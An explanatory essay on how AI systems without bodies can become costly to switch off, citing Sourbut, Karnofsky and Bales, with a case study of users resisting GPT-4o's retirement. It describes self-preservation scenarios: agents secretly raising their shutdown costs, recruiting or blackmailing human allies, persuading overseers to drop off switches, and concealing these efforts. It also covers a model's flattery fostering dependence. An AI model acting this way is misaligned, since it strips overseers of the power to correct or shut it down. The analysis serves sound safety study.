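# How AI systems without bodies could gain influence through human institutions and become costly to switch off

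## The argument that an AI without a body can be costly to switch off

The artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in wide use are programs that run on computers in data centres. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, builds and trains the model at the core of a system. An operator, which may be the developer or one of its customers, runs the system for its own purposes. Some systems only answer questions, while others work as AI agents, which take actions over many steps with little human direction, such as sending messages, spending money or publishing text.

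An AI does not need a body to gain influence through human institutions, but many people find its lack of one reassuring. A program cannot bar the door of the server room. If it misbehaves, someone can cut the power or, more likely, withdraw its access, retire the model or halt its training; "shutdown" here means any of these. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online essay for people who often hear this argument, attributes it to an imagined sceptic who sees little danger in even a strong AI as long as nobody puts it in a robot. The sceptic argues that an AI without a body has hardly any power, and that people can unplug it if it ever gains too much.

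The reply grants that a program cannot physically resist. It starts from what unplugging involves:

1. Shutdown is a human decision. Someone with authority has to order it, and someone with access has to carry it out.
2. The people who decide weigh what they expect to lose by it, in money, disrupted work, reputation, votes or legal exposure. Those expected losses together make up the shutdown cost.
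3. An AI system can affect that cost. People read its words, some arrangements let it earn and spend money, and its work can become something that people rely on.
4. A system can therefore become hard to switch off without a body, and without unlimited ability.

"Hard" here means costly, and people can choose to accept the losses. The premises are compatible with companies switching AI systems off, as OpenAI temporarily did twice in 2026. They also include no claim that an AI system wants to keep running.

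The first two premises have exceptions. An automatic cut-out stops a system at a preset limit without a new decision, though people chose the limit and can raise it. An engineer who smells smoke shuts the system off without weighing costs and benefits. But people do weigh them when retiring a popular model or cancelling a government contract, which is slower and involves meetings and lawyers. Most of the dispute is about the third premise. A system without a body has to work through institutional levers, meaning existing human arrangements, such as a company, a court, a market or a newspaper, that anyone can use to get results without force.

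### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Oliver Sourbut wrote *Can't we just unplug it?* after officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked him that question. Technical writing on off switches usually begins with a system's motive to avoid shutdown. A system can often do its task better if nobody stops it, so it may have reason to resist unless its designers have solved corrigibility, the open problem of building a system that is disposed to accept correction and shutdown. Sourbut treats motive as a separate question and asks what makes anything, AI or not, hard to turn off.

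Sourbut names six properties that can make a thing costly to switch off, and thinks that any one of them can be enough. Rapidity means that it gains power faster than people can react, as a flash flood does. Imperceptibility means that nobody notices the gain, or the harmful purpose behind it, until late, as in a treacherous coup. Robustness means redundancy. Software engineers try to remove any single point of failure, so a well-built service keeps running when someone unplugs some of its machines. Expansionism means copying and growth, as with computer viruses and invasive weeds, and software is very easy to copy. The other two properties are dependence and defence.

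Dependence and defence matter most to the argument about cost, because they affect whether people who can stop a system will choose to. Speed, stealth, redundancy and copying affect whether people can stop it at all.

Sourbut uses "dependence" to mean that other valuable things rely on a system, so removing it would damage them. He compares this to institutions that are "too big to fail", such as large banks, power generation and telecoms. Closing a reckless bank hurts blameless depositors, so officials hesitate to do it. He thinks a second effect may be more important. Anyone who values what the removal would destroy, whether as a livelihood or merely as a comfort, has a reason to oppose it, so dependence also creates a lobby for keeping the system.

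People with no money at stake may also oppose switching off AI systems. Sourbut expected the first real pressure against unplugging them to come from dependence, with emotional attachment and concern for the systems' welfare mattering as much as economics. His best guess was that concern for their welfare was misplaced for the systems of the time, though he added that nobody knows. He concluded that letting people see AI systems as pets, friends or partners carries large risks, even where companies could profit from it.

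Defence covers whatever a system can use against an attempt to disable it. Sourbut's list includes weapons, hacking, propaganda, public relations and the protection of laws and norms. His examples include militaries and dangerous animals, but large companies are the useful comparison for a program with no body. When a regulator tries to close a company, the company hires lawyers, briefs journalists and reminds legislators how many of their voters it employs. Much of the effect comes before any such attempt, because a regulator who knows about the company's legal department chooses cases carefully. Sourbut points out that a defence held in reserve can deter. He judged that AI systems could already write persuasive material, or nearly so, and left open what rights the law might one day give them. The clearest protection would be legal personhood, the capacity to hold property, make contracts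 and sue in one's own name. But an AI system can benefit from the law without it, because the company that runs the system already has rights and can go to court over them.

Dependence also makes it unclear who the "we" that unplugs an AI system would be, a question Sourbut admits he leaves underdeveloped. A hospital that uses an AI system to sort incoming patients, for example, can cancel its contract, but the system keeps running everywhere else. The developer can retire the model for all customers, but will then face complaints from all of them. The company that owns the data centre can cut off the developer, but would breach a contract by doing so. A government can order any of them to act, and must then answer to courts and voters. Each can reasonably say that the decision belongs to someone else. Sourbut compares this to climate policy, where collective action is difficult even though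 the harm is fairly clear. The harm from pandemics and AI is more ambiguous, and he expects agreement about the trade-offs to be harder to reach.

### A worked example

Invented figures can show how much dependence changes the decision. Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to assign drivers to loads. Its managers discover a fault and estimate a 2% chance that the fault will cause a $50 million disaster over the coming year. The expected harm of leaving the system on is 0.02 × $50 million, or $1 million.

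In the agent's first month, the human dispatchers are still in the building. The managers stop the agent, which costs $200,000 in overtime and a cancelled licence.

Suppose instead that the discovery comes two years later. The dispatchers have left, the customer contracts assume the agent's faster turnaround, and nobody remembers how to use the old software. Stopping the agent would cost $6 million, so the managers leave it on. The agent is as dangerous as in the first case and has done nothing to protect itself.

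In general, if *p* is the probability of disaster, *D* the damage and *C* the cost of stopping, stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*D*. This threshold rises from 0.4% in the first month to 12% after two years, so the managers then need to believe disaster is thirty times as likely before they act.

So far they may be right. If the two sums include everyone's losses, spending $6 million to avoid an expected $1 million loss is a bad deal, and it makes more sense to repair the fault with the system running. The case changes when the cost of stopping and the harm fall on different people. Suppose the company would pay only $5 million of the $50 million, and other road users and customers would bear the rest without compensation. The company's own expected loss would then be $100,000, which is less than the cost of stopping even in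 the first month.

| Situation | Expected harm to everyone | Expected harm to the company (one tenth) | Cost of stopping | Choice if the company counts all the harm | Choice if it counts its own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month, 2% chance | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.2 million | Stop | Leave on |
| After two years, 2% chance | $1 million | $0.1 million | $6 million | Leave on | Leave on |
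| After two years, 20% chance | $10 million | $1 million | $6 million | Stop | Leave on |

After two years, no evidence would persuade a company that counts only its own losses to stop the agent. Even if disaster were certain, it would cost the company $5 million, which is less than the $6 million cost of stopping the agent.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, list earlier examples of this pattern in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), including American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines. Firms in those industries competed by neglecting safety because others bore much of the harm, and the races ended once regulation made the firms bear it. Liability for the full $50 million would likewise bring the freight company's decision back into line with everyone's interest, but it would not reduce the $6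 million on the other side of the comparison. To address that, Sourbut suggests avoiding reliance on capable but unproven systems and planning in advance how to relieve the damage if one has to be switched off. The company could start by keeping a few dispatchers in practice, which would cost little.

### Sought and unsought costs

The freight company's $6 million cost of stopping the agent built up because people rearranged their work around a useful tool. The cost could also have reached $6 million if the agent had read an email about its coming removal and written to the company's largest customers to warn them of late deliveries, leading them to complain. The two cases would look alike on the managers' spreadsheet. The cost is sought in the second case, because the agent acted to raise it, and unsought in the first, where it arose without any such action.

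An AI system that tries to make itself costly to switch off calls for different remedies from one that becomes so without trying. The attempt is evidence about how the system behaves, and it can be addressed through the system's training, its access to email and money, and monitoring of what it does. Without such an attempt, the cost may be no evidence against the system, since even a perfectly obedient agent can be ruinous to remove. That problem can be addressed through contracts, staffing and fallback plans.

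Shutdown costs that an agent creates deliberately can also backfire if people discover what it is doing. Managers who learn that their agent has been secretly writing to customers will raise their estimate of the chance of disaster above 2%. If they raise it to 20%, the expected harm becomes $10 million, more than the $6 million shutdown cost that the letters helped to create, and the agent's campaign causes the shutdown it was meant to prevent. An AI system that seeks to protect itself therefore has to hide its efforts or make them look like ordinary good service. Costs that arise without such efforts don't carry this risk, because they grow openly and people welcome them.

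Some cases are hard to classify as sought or unsought costs. A chatbot trained to please its users may win their devotion, and they may then protest when the developer retires it. The chatbot's behaviour raised the cost of retiring it, but the cost is unsought because the chatbot would have flattered them even with no prospect of shutdown. A developer that makes it awkward for customers to switch to a rival raises the cost deliberately, but the AI system has no part in this. If an operator instructs an agent to raise money for its own running costs, the agent does act to keep itself going, so the cost of shutting it down is sought, although a person set the aim. One test is whether the system would have behaved the same way if nobody could shut it down, which can be very hard to establish outside a controlled experiment.

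Sourbut's discussion of incentives fits this division fairly well. Developers competing for customers have clear reasons to make their systems robust and widely relied upon. The incentive to hide, defend itself and spread lies more with the system, and he expected those properties to arrive later, with AI that understands its own situation. On that view, AI systems would become costly to switch off before any of them tried to be. A reader commenting on *Can’t we just unplug it?* imagined how the first situation could lead to the second. Society comes to depend on many limited AI systems, economically and emotionally, until removing them is unthinkable even if people agreed that keeping them carried a 1% risk of human extinction. A far more capable system then emerges among them and benefits from that dependence, which it did nothing to create.

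### Earlier versions of the argument

Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer, essayist and sceptic, gave an early statement of the third premise in *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk published on his website Idle Words. He remarked that an AI would at first be sitting on a server and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants". He meant this as a weakness, but others took it as a description of how an AI might get things done.

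Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay on whether AI could defeat humanity develops this argument at length. (Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.) He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems of roughly human ability want to overpower humanity and cooperate to do it. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He argues that people's ability to turn off the servers would make things harder for the AI systems but isn't much comfort.

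His reason is that the systems could recruit human allies, by deception, by threats or by sincere promises of good treatment later. They could reward them with valuable inventions or instructions for making money. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Because this property would officially belong to humans, the authorities would find it hard to detect the AI systems' base or respond to it. In time the base might have enough allies and destructive power that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Governments might also still be unsure how serious the threat was.

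That hesitation is a cost of shutting the AI down, though it depends partly on weapons. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* criticizes Karnofsky's larger claim for assuming that AI systems can coordinate fluidly across their whole population. The criticism is fair, because a takeover by hundreds of millions of copies does seem to need such coordination. But even without weapons, a single AI can be costly to switch off if one decision-maker is reluctant to do it.

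A shorter version of the argument compares the AI to a dictator. *Memetic Judo #2* credits Karl von Wendt with the remark that if an AI could not greatly change the world without a body, neither could a human dictator, who cannot invade a country alone. The dictator gives orders and others do the fighting. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, give the example of crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that an AI could get people to help it by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking.

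*Memetic Judo #2* groups the people who help the AI by what they know and want, since their motives may differ. Some, such as remote contractors, do not know that they are working for an AI. Others, including campaigners for AI rights and people who have accepted its promises, believe that it is harmless or on their side. Some are blackmailed, and a few want to see harm done. Anyone in these groups who acts or speaks for the system is its human representative. The essay assumes an AI with the skills of a human expert, not a superintelligence, so that its argument does not depend on a premise that skeptics would reject.

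By 2025 the literature on losing control of AI commonly included both reliance and manipulation as reasons an AI could be costly to switch off. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), which collects expert statements, lists the two separately. Reliance means that AI systems become so enmeshed in infrastructure that people hesitate to stop them. Competition makes this worse, because a general who keeps a human in charge of every decision may fear losing to one who does not. Writers on "gradual disempowerment" extend this argument to whole societies. Manipulation means that a system deliberately makes itself indispensable to powerful people or ordinary users. Dan Hendrycks, one of the experts quoted, imagines AI agents convincing their overseers that an off switch within easy reach is a liability because it makes the agents less reliable. These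 predictions show what experts fear but are not evidence that the fears are correct. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) is closer to observation. In it, one of the institute's researchers describes loss of control in 2026 as a gradual erosion of human oversight that has already begun, with models in research settings altering code to avoid shutdown.

### Objections and replies

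AI systems need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people provide all of them. The imagined sceptic in *Memetic Judo #2* infers that an AI would probably not turn against the people who maintain its servers. This is a good point against stories of sudden violent takeover. It does little to weaken the argument that an AI can become costly to switch off, because in that argument the AI benefits from having its maintenance staff at work and content.

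*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, from power-to, the ability to do a broad range of things. An AI system could gain power over people by growing rich and employing them. Force would be risky because people would retaliate, perhaps by trying to shut the system down, with help from other AI systems. Trade is less risky, and on one prominent view it also makes conflict less likely, because both sides lose when it stops. An AI system that still needs human labour may therefore do better by paying for it.

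Bales also thinks that power over people is only worth having within a range of ability that he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system cannot get such power, and a vastly superior one would gain little from human work and have little to fear from human anger. A system that needed people to keep its servers running would be inside the zone, if there is one, and Bales is not sure that there is. He is sceptical of AI takeover generally, and he notes that paid work for an AI might leave the workers better able to live as they wish. If anything, that would make the system harder to remove, because well-paid contractors would have no complaint and would be sorry to lose their client. Technicians could still physically switch the system off, but they normally act on their employer's orders, so the decision would usually rest with whoever gives those orders.

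Ceglowski objects that intelligence is not power. He says Stephen Hawking could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Einstein was stronger, but he would have had to use force, and the cat might have resisted successfully. Ceglowski also cites the Australian soldiers who set out to massacre emus with machine guns in the 1930s and failed because the birds scattered.

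The examples count against the idea that a clever enough mind can make anyone do anything. They are weaker against an AI that works through institutions, because people, unlike cats, can read, sign contracts and work for wages. Hawking could also have asked someone else to put the cat in the carrier. The emus may even support the argument that an AI without a body can be costly to switch off. They had no plan and no weapons, and they survived because the people who ordered the hunt found it more trouble than it was worth.

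Cegłowski also argues that a brilliant AI might lack ambition, like his brilliant roommate, who mostly lay about playing video games. This bears only on costs an AI deliberately creates. An idle system that a hospital depends on would still be costly to remove. He also advises readers to take an "outside view": when very clever people make an airtight case for something bizarre, readers should notice how much those people resemble a cult and keep their distance. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, accepts that weirdness is some evidence against an idea. But it replies that judging the Wright brothers by the psychology of cranks would have given the wrong answer, so one has to look at the engineering. For shutdown costs, that means looking at what actual organisations do when someone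 proposes to remove a system, which doesn't require a theory of superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of the objection. They argue that power is what matters, defining it as the ability to modify one's environment, and that humans have always gained it through their tools. They expect AI capabilities to keep growing but deny that AI systems must gain power as a result, because people can intervene with audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system at a set threshold, and the rule of "least privilege", which gives a program only the access its task requires. Kapoor likewise said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices to wield real-world power.

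Both sides of the argument hold that AI systems get their power from people's decisions, but they disagree about how freely people will grant it and whether they can take it back. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace and that much adoption bypasses institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, another in which adoption by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. These figures date from 2025 or earlier, and they measure use rather than dependence. A doctor who runs a treatment plan past a chatbot can stop tomorrow with little harm done. The figures do suggest a difficulty for audits and access rules, because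 where staff took up a tool without asking, nobody has a list of what would break if it disappeared.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They point out that subjects in some persuasion tests give up nothing, or only something small, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity, so the tests tell us little about whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. Even if their prediction is correct, an AI could still become more costly to switch off, because small favours may be enough. It may take only a few thousand people who each sign a petition, write an angry message or threaten to cancel a subscription, and people who enjoy using a system do not think of any of that as acting against their interests.

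The comparison with a dictator is also flawed, because a dictator's followers obey in expectation of rewards for obedience and punishment for refusal, and because each expects the others to obey. A dictator has a treasury and a police force to back his orders. A program on a rented server has neither, and people have little reason to trust its promises if it cannot own what it promises or be held responsible for breaking its word. The comparison with a crime boss in prison is not much better, since he built his organisation and his reputation for violence before he was imprisoned.

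This objection largely succeeds. The comparison shows that a body is unnecessary for someone who already commands an organisation, but it does not show how an AI would come to command one. Karnofsky answers that AI systems could earn money and share it, and Bales likewise treats wealth as a way to direct human labour. The argument then depends on whether an agent can get money, whether somebody will hold it on the agent's behalf, and whether that person stays loyal when keeping the money would be easier. Threats have a similar limit, because they give a target who can switch the system off a reason to do so.

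The objection does not apply when a system becomes costly to switch off without seeking to, because the system then needs no followers to obey it. People who like the system or need it for their work already benefit from using it, and the prospect of losing it is enough to make them object.

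## GPT-4o: users who resisted a model's retirement

OpenAI tried twice to retire GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. In August 2025 it removed the model without notice and brought it back about a day later because users protested. In February 2026 it went through with the removal after two weeks' notice, despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures. Comparing the two attempts is useful, though imperfect, because the model, the company and the complaint were much the same both times.

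### August 2025: a removal that lasted a day

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from its release in May 2024, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that there was no transition period and that old GPT-4o conversations now opened in GPT-5. Programmers and businesses that used the model through OpenAI's API, which lets other software call a model directly, kept their access and had a published retirement policy to plan around.

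OpenAI wanted to spare people a confusing menu of models, which few of them had ever used. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that before the launch fewer than 1% of free users, and 7% of Plus subscribers, used a "reasoning" model on a given day. Willison (2025) took the figures as a sign that few people had ever switched from GPT-4o.

Complaints began within hours. On 8 August Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. Four days later he announced that all paying users had it back and promised "plenty of notice" of any future retirement. Free users stayed on GPT-5, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. Altman also admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them,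 as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

Some of the anger arose because people were comparing a model they knew well with a new one that was malfunctioning. GPT-5 relied on an automatic switch to send each question to a suitable version of the model, and the switch failed for much of launch day. In an update that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

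### Why users objected

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the first protest through #keep4o, the hashtag its supporters used on X. She collected 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers labelled each one by hand. About 13% of the posts described reliance on GPT-4o for work. One user called the model a partner in a creative business and its sudden loss a huge blow. About 27% described emotional attachment, often in the language of bereavement, and 6% described both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's categories.

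Lai also concludes that the removal of choice turned private disappointment into a collective demand. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Expressions of grief showed no such pattern. Among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% used the language of rights, but there were only 31 of these posts.

That is weak evidence that the loss of choice was a trigger. The figures come from matching keywords within single posts, and a person angry enough to write "forced" may also write "rights", whatever caused the anger. Lai herself treats the pattern as an association. OpenAI's remedy doesn't settle the question either, because it restored the model along with the choice.

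The posts came from 381 accounts writing in English on one platform over nine days, and people who didn't mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag. The 27% is therefore a share of protest posts, and is no basis for estimating how many ChatGPT users felt attached to GPT-4o.

Lai is more convincing on why attached users complained instead of leaving. She draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who held that dissatisfied customers can either leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Customers who can find the same thing elsewhere leave without complaining. But many #keep4o posters believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o. One, who had named a persona Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". For someone who believes this, no competitor sells a replacement, so the only useful response is to put pressure on OpenAI.

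### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI on 26 August, less than three weeks after GPT-4o's return (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The family's law firm, Edelson (2026), describes the case as the first wrongful-death suit against the company. The parents allege that GPT-4o fostered a psychological dependence in their son, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

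Seven more suits followed on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Their central claim was that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and dangerously sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) (Fortune, 2025). In their request to have the cases heard together, the plaintiffs listed the features they said fostered dependence: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, constant prompting to continue, and availability at any hour (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). OpenAI supported the request, which a judge heard on 30 January 2026 and granted for twelve cases on 3 February. Press reports counted thirteen, but the court left out one that lacked proof of proper notice.

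These are allegations. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more suits that it expects to join the same proceeding. The Daily Journal reported that a separate federal suit will go ahead. It concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after hundreds of hours with GPT-4o, which allegedly reinforced his belief that his family and friends were spying on him.

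The plaintiffs and the protesters both describe a chatbot that remembered them, took their side and was always available. These traits are much of what the plaintiffs call a defect, but the protesters wanted to keep them.

### February 2026: the retirement that held

On 29 January 2026, the day before the court hearing, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model in 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational warmth. It had since used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let OpenAI focus on the models that most people used. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 and two smaller models from ChatGPT on the same date, but thought that only GPT-4o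 needed "special context".

OpenAI's announcement did not mention harm to users. But people briefed on the decision told The Wall Street Journal, in a report that To Vima republished, that officials had found the model's potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. In October 2025, during a live session swamped with questions about GPT-4o, Altman had told users that the model was harming some people but that paying adults would keep it for the time being.

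Judging by use of the hashtag, the second protest was larger than the first. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that daily posts peaked around the February retirement. Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) reported 21,900 signatures on one petition. Another petition demanded that Sam Altman be retired instead. When Altman appeared on a podcast the week before the retirement, the host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, found people using the API to train imitations of GPT-4o on their own computers. These users did the copying themselves, and Sourbut lists copying as one of the properties that make a thing hard to switch off.

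OpenAI retired the model anyway but did not switch it off everywhere. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and university customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and it remained available through the API. OpenAI also removed the version best known to ChatGPT users from the API on 17 February, but Wu still found an older version there in August 2026.

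### What changed between the two attempts

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days; about nine weeks for business customers' custom chatbots |
| Substitute | GPT-5, launched the same day and partly faulty | GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth |
| Users affected | Everyone on the default model | About 0.1% of users a day, all of them paying |
| Wrongful-death suits against OpenAI | None | Several, among twelve cases that a court was grouping together |
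| Outcome | Reversed in about a day for paying users | Went ahead |

The fall in users probably did the most to reduce what OpenAI stood to lose by retiring GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% of users is about 100,000 people, while the Wall Street Journal suggested it could be hundreds of thousands. If 100,000 subscribers paying $20 a month all cancelled, OpenAI would lose $2 million a month, which a company of its size can bear. In August, by contrast, OpenAI was risking the goodwill of most of its customers in the week of its biggest launch.

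OpenAI's own decisions partly explain the 0.1% figure, however. After August, only paying users could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. From September, ChatGPT could also switch to another model when a conversation turned emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Whether or not OpenAI meant to move people off GPT-4o, these steps reduced the number who would notice its removal. A developer can make a model easier to shut down in this way without persuading anyone that the shutdown is right.

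Advance notice seems to have done less to calm people. It gave users time to try other models and save their conversations, but it also gave the campaign a deadline to organise around. This fits Lai's account, because users who hear two weeks ahead that a model is being retired still have no say in the decision. Notice did remove the complaint that the retirement came as a surprise. OpenAI had promised plenty of notice, and it kept that promise if fifteen days is long enough to count.

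People disagree about how well the newer models replaced GPT-4o. Many protesters held that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that claim by running 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, five times each with GPT-4o and two later models. An automated judge gave 2,100 replies scores out of ten. For empathy, GPT-4o averaged 8.73 and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and somewhat worse at holding back from advice best left to professionals (9.28 against 9.70). Early in a conversation where a child disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

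The crisis scores support OpenAI's view that its newer models are safer, but the empathy scores are weaker evidence about what users lost. The test used GPT-5-mini, while subscribers were told to switch to GPT-5.2, and the AI judge gave nearly everything about nine out of ten. The conversations also lasted only ten turns, whereas people who missed GPT-4o had talked to it for months. A new model can be just as kind in each reply and still seem unfamiliar to them.

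The lawsuits raised the cost to OpenAI of leaving the model on. A developer, like the freight company, has less reason to stop a system while others bear the harm. OpenAI faced no wrongful-death suits when it restored GPT-4o. By February it faced several, and continuing to offer a model that its own chief executive had called harmful to some users could only have made them harder to defend. Plaintiffs' lawyers credit their lawsuits with pushing the company to act. They have an interest in thinking so, but what the Journal's sources said about the decision is at least consistent with that view.

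All of these conditions changed together, so nobody can tell from this case how much each contributed. But protesters posted more in February and OpenAI gave them less, which counts against the idea that more protest wins larger concessions.

### The model's part in the resistance

GPT-4o's agreeable manner came from its training. People involved told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the users' preferences. If users pick the more flattering answer even slightly more often, a model trained on their choices will flatter more. The Journal's sources also credited GPT-4o with large increases in ChatGPT's daily users.

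An April 2025 update made ChatGPT so flattering that users began to bait it. When somebody asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised. OpenAI withdrew the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's review, which acknowledged that expert testers had thought the model "felt slightly off" before release. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it had liked it. Users' approval had also shaped the model in training.

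Users could resist GPT-4o's retirement without the model having any goals of its own. It was flattering people months before OpenAI first tried to retire it, so the difficulty of retiring it that this flattery created counts as unsought. Nobody has shown that the model planned to stay in service or tried to recruit defenders. The AI agents in a later case, by contrast, asked strangers for money to keep running.

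Users surely talked to GPT-4o about its retirement, and a model inclined to agree with people would probably have agreed with those who wanted it to stay. Such replies could have made those users more determined. But the model would also have agreed with users who thought it was time to move on, so this would have been a poor way to campaign against its retirement.

A company's choices can favour models that people defend, even if no model tries to win their support. Users' affection kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for six more months. OpenAI also made its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, warmer in response to the protest. That made GPT-4o easier to retire, but may make the next model harder to retire if people grow attached to the same qualities again.

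### Whether the attachment is a safety problem

An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" put the critics' view bluntly in November 2025: "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". Roon later deleted the post, which Wu quotes. Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech professor who sits on OpenAI's council on well-being, told the Journal that the model "kept a lot of people glued to it", which could be harmful. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, says that most of the 300 cases of delusion it has collected involve GPT-4o.

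Critics who worry about control add that a developer needs to be able to withdraw a faulty model, and that people who love the model will try to prevent it. Keeman and Keeman cite one researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The events of August 2025 support this concern. About a week before launching GPT-5, OpenAI published a post conceding that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, yet it restored the model within a day of removing it. If OpenAI had found a more dangerous fault, it might have refused to restore the model, but it would have faced opposition from the same users.

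Users reply that their loss was real. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and called its removal evil. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said that her chatbot persona had made her more confident, and feared that losing GPT-4o might lead some users to suicide. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people who relied on the model for support were losing a relationship and might grieve as they would for a friend. That loss does not depend on whether GPT-4o felt anything in return. Like the lawsuits, these are individual accounts, and nobody knows whether the model prevented more deaths than it contributed to.

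Wu's study gives the best picture of what the protesters asked for. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and answer for them, slightly more than the 42% that asked for GPT-4o to return or remain. About 20% wanted more control over which model they used, and 12% wanted fair notice or an adequate substitute. Only 1% wanted compensation or similar redress. Another 13% objected to the way others portrayed them, for instance as addicts or as deluded. The reasons were just as mixed:

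| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent substitute | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and shared working history | 11% |

A post could count under two reasons. The sample is far larger than Lai's and covers 38 languages, but it has the same main limitation, which is that it includes only people who chose to post under a protest hashtag. About 6,300 accounts wrote the posts, averaging roughly ten each. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the posts into categories. Wu has so far checked only how it classified the reasons, using 200 posts and one human coder. The broad pattern is probably sound, but the exact percentages may change.

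Most of these demands are reasonable, and meeting them would make retirement easier. Business customers expect notice, an explanation and help with moving, and OpenAI already had a published policy for its API customers. But the smaller petition *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, with 1,196 signatures, asked for a "Classic Mode" in which subscribers could use GPT-4o indefinitely. If OpenAI agreed to that, it would give up the power to withdraw a model over its effects on the users who like it most.

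### Ways to lower the cost

Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Microsoft's AI division, proposed designing AI systems to prevent such attachment. In an essay later in August 2025, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he warned of "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that show all the outward signs of consciousness without having it. He thought developers could build such a system within two or three years, using methods that largely existed already. He feared that many people would come to believe the illusion and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He urged companies not to claim or suggest that their systems are conscious, and to leave out features that encourage that belief.

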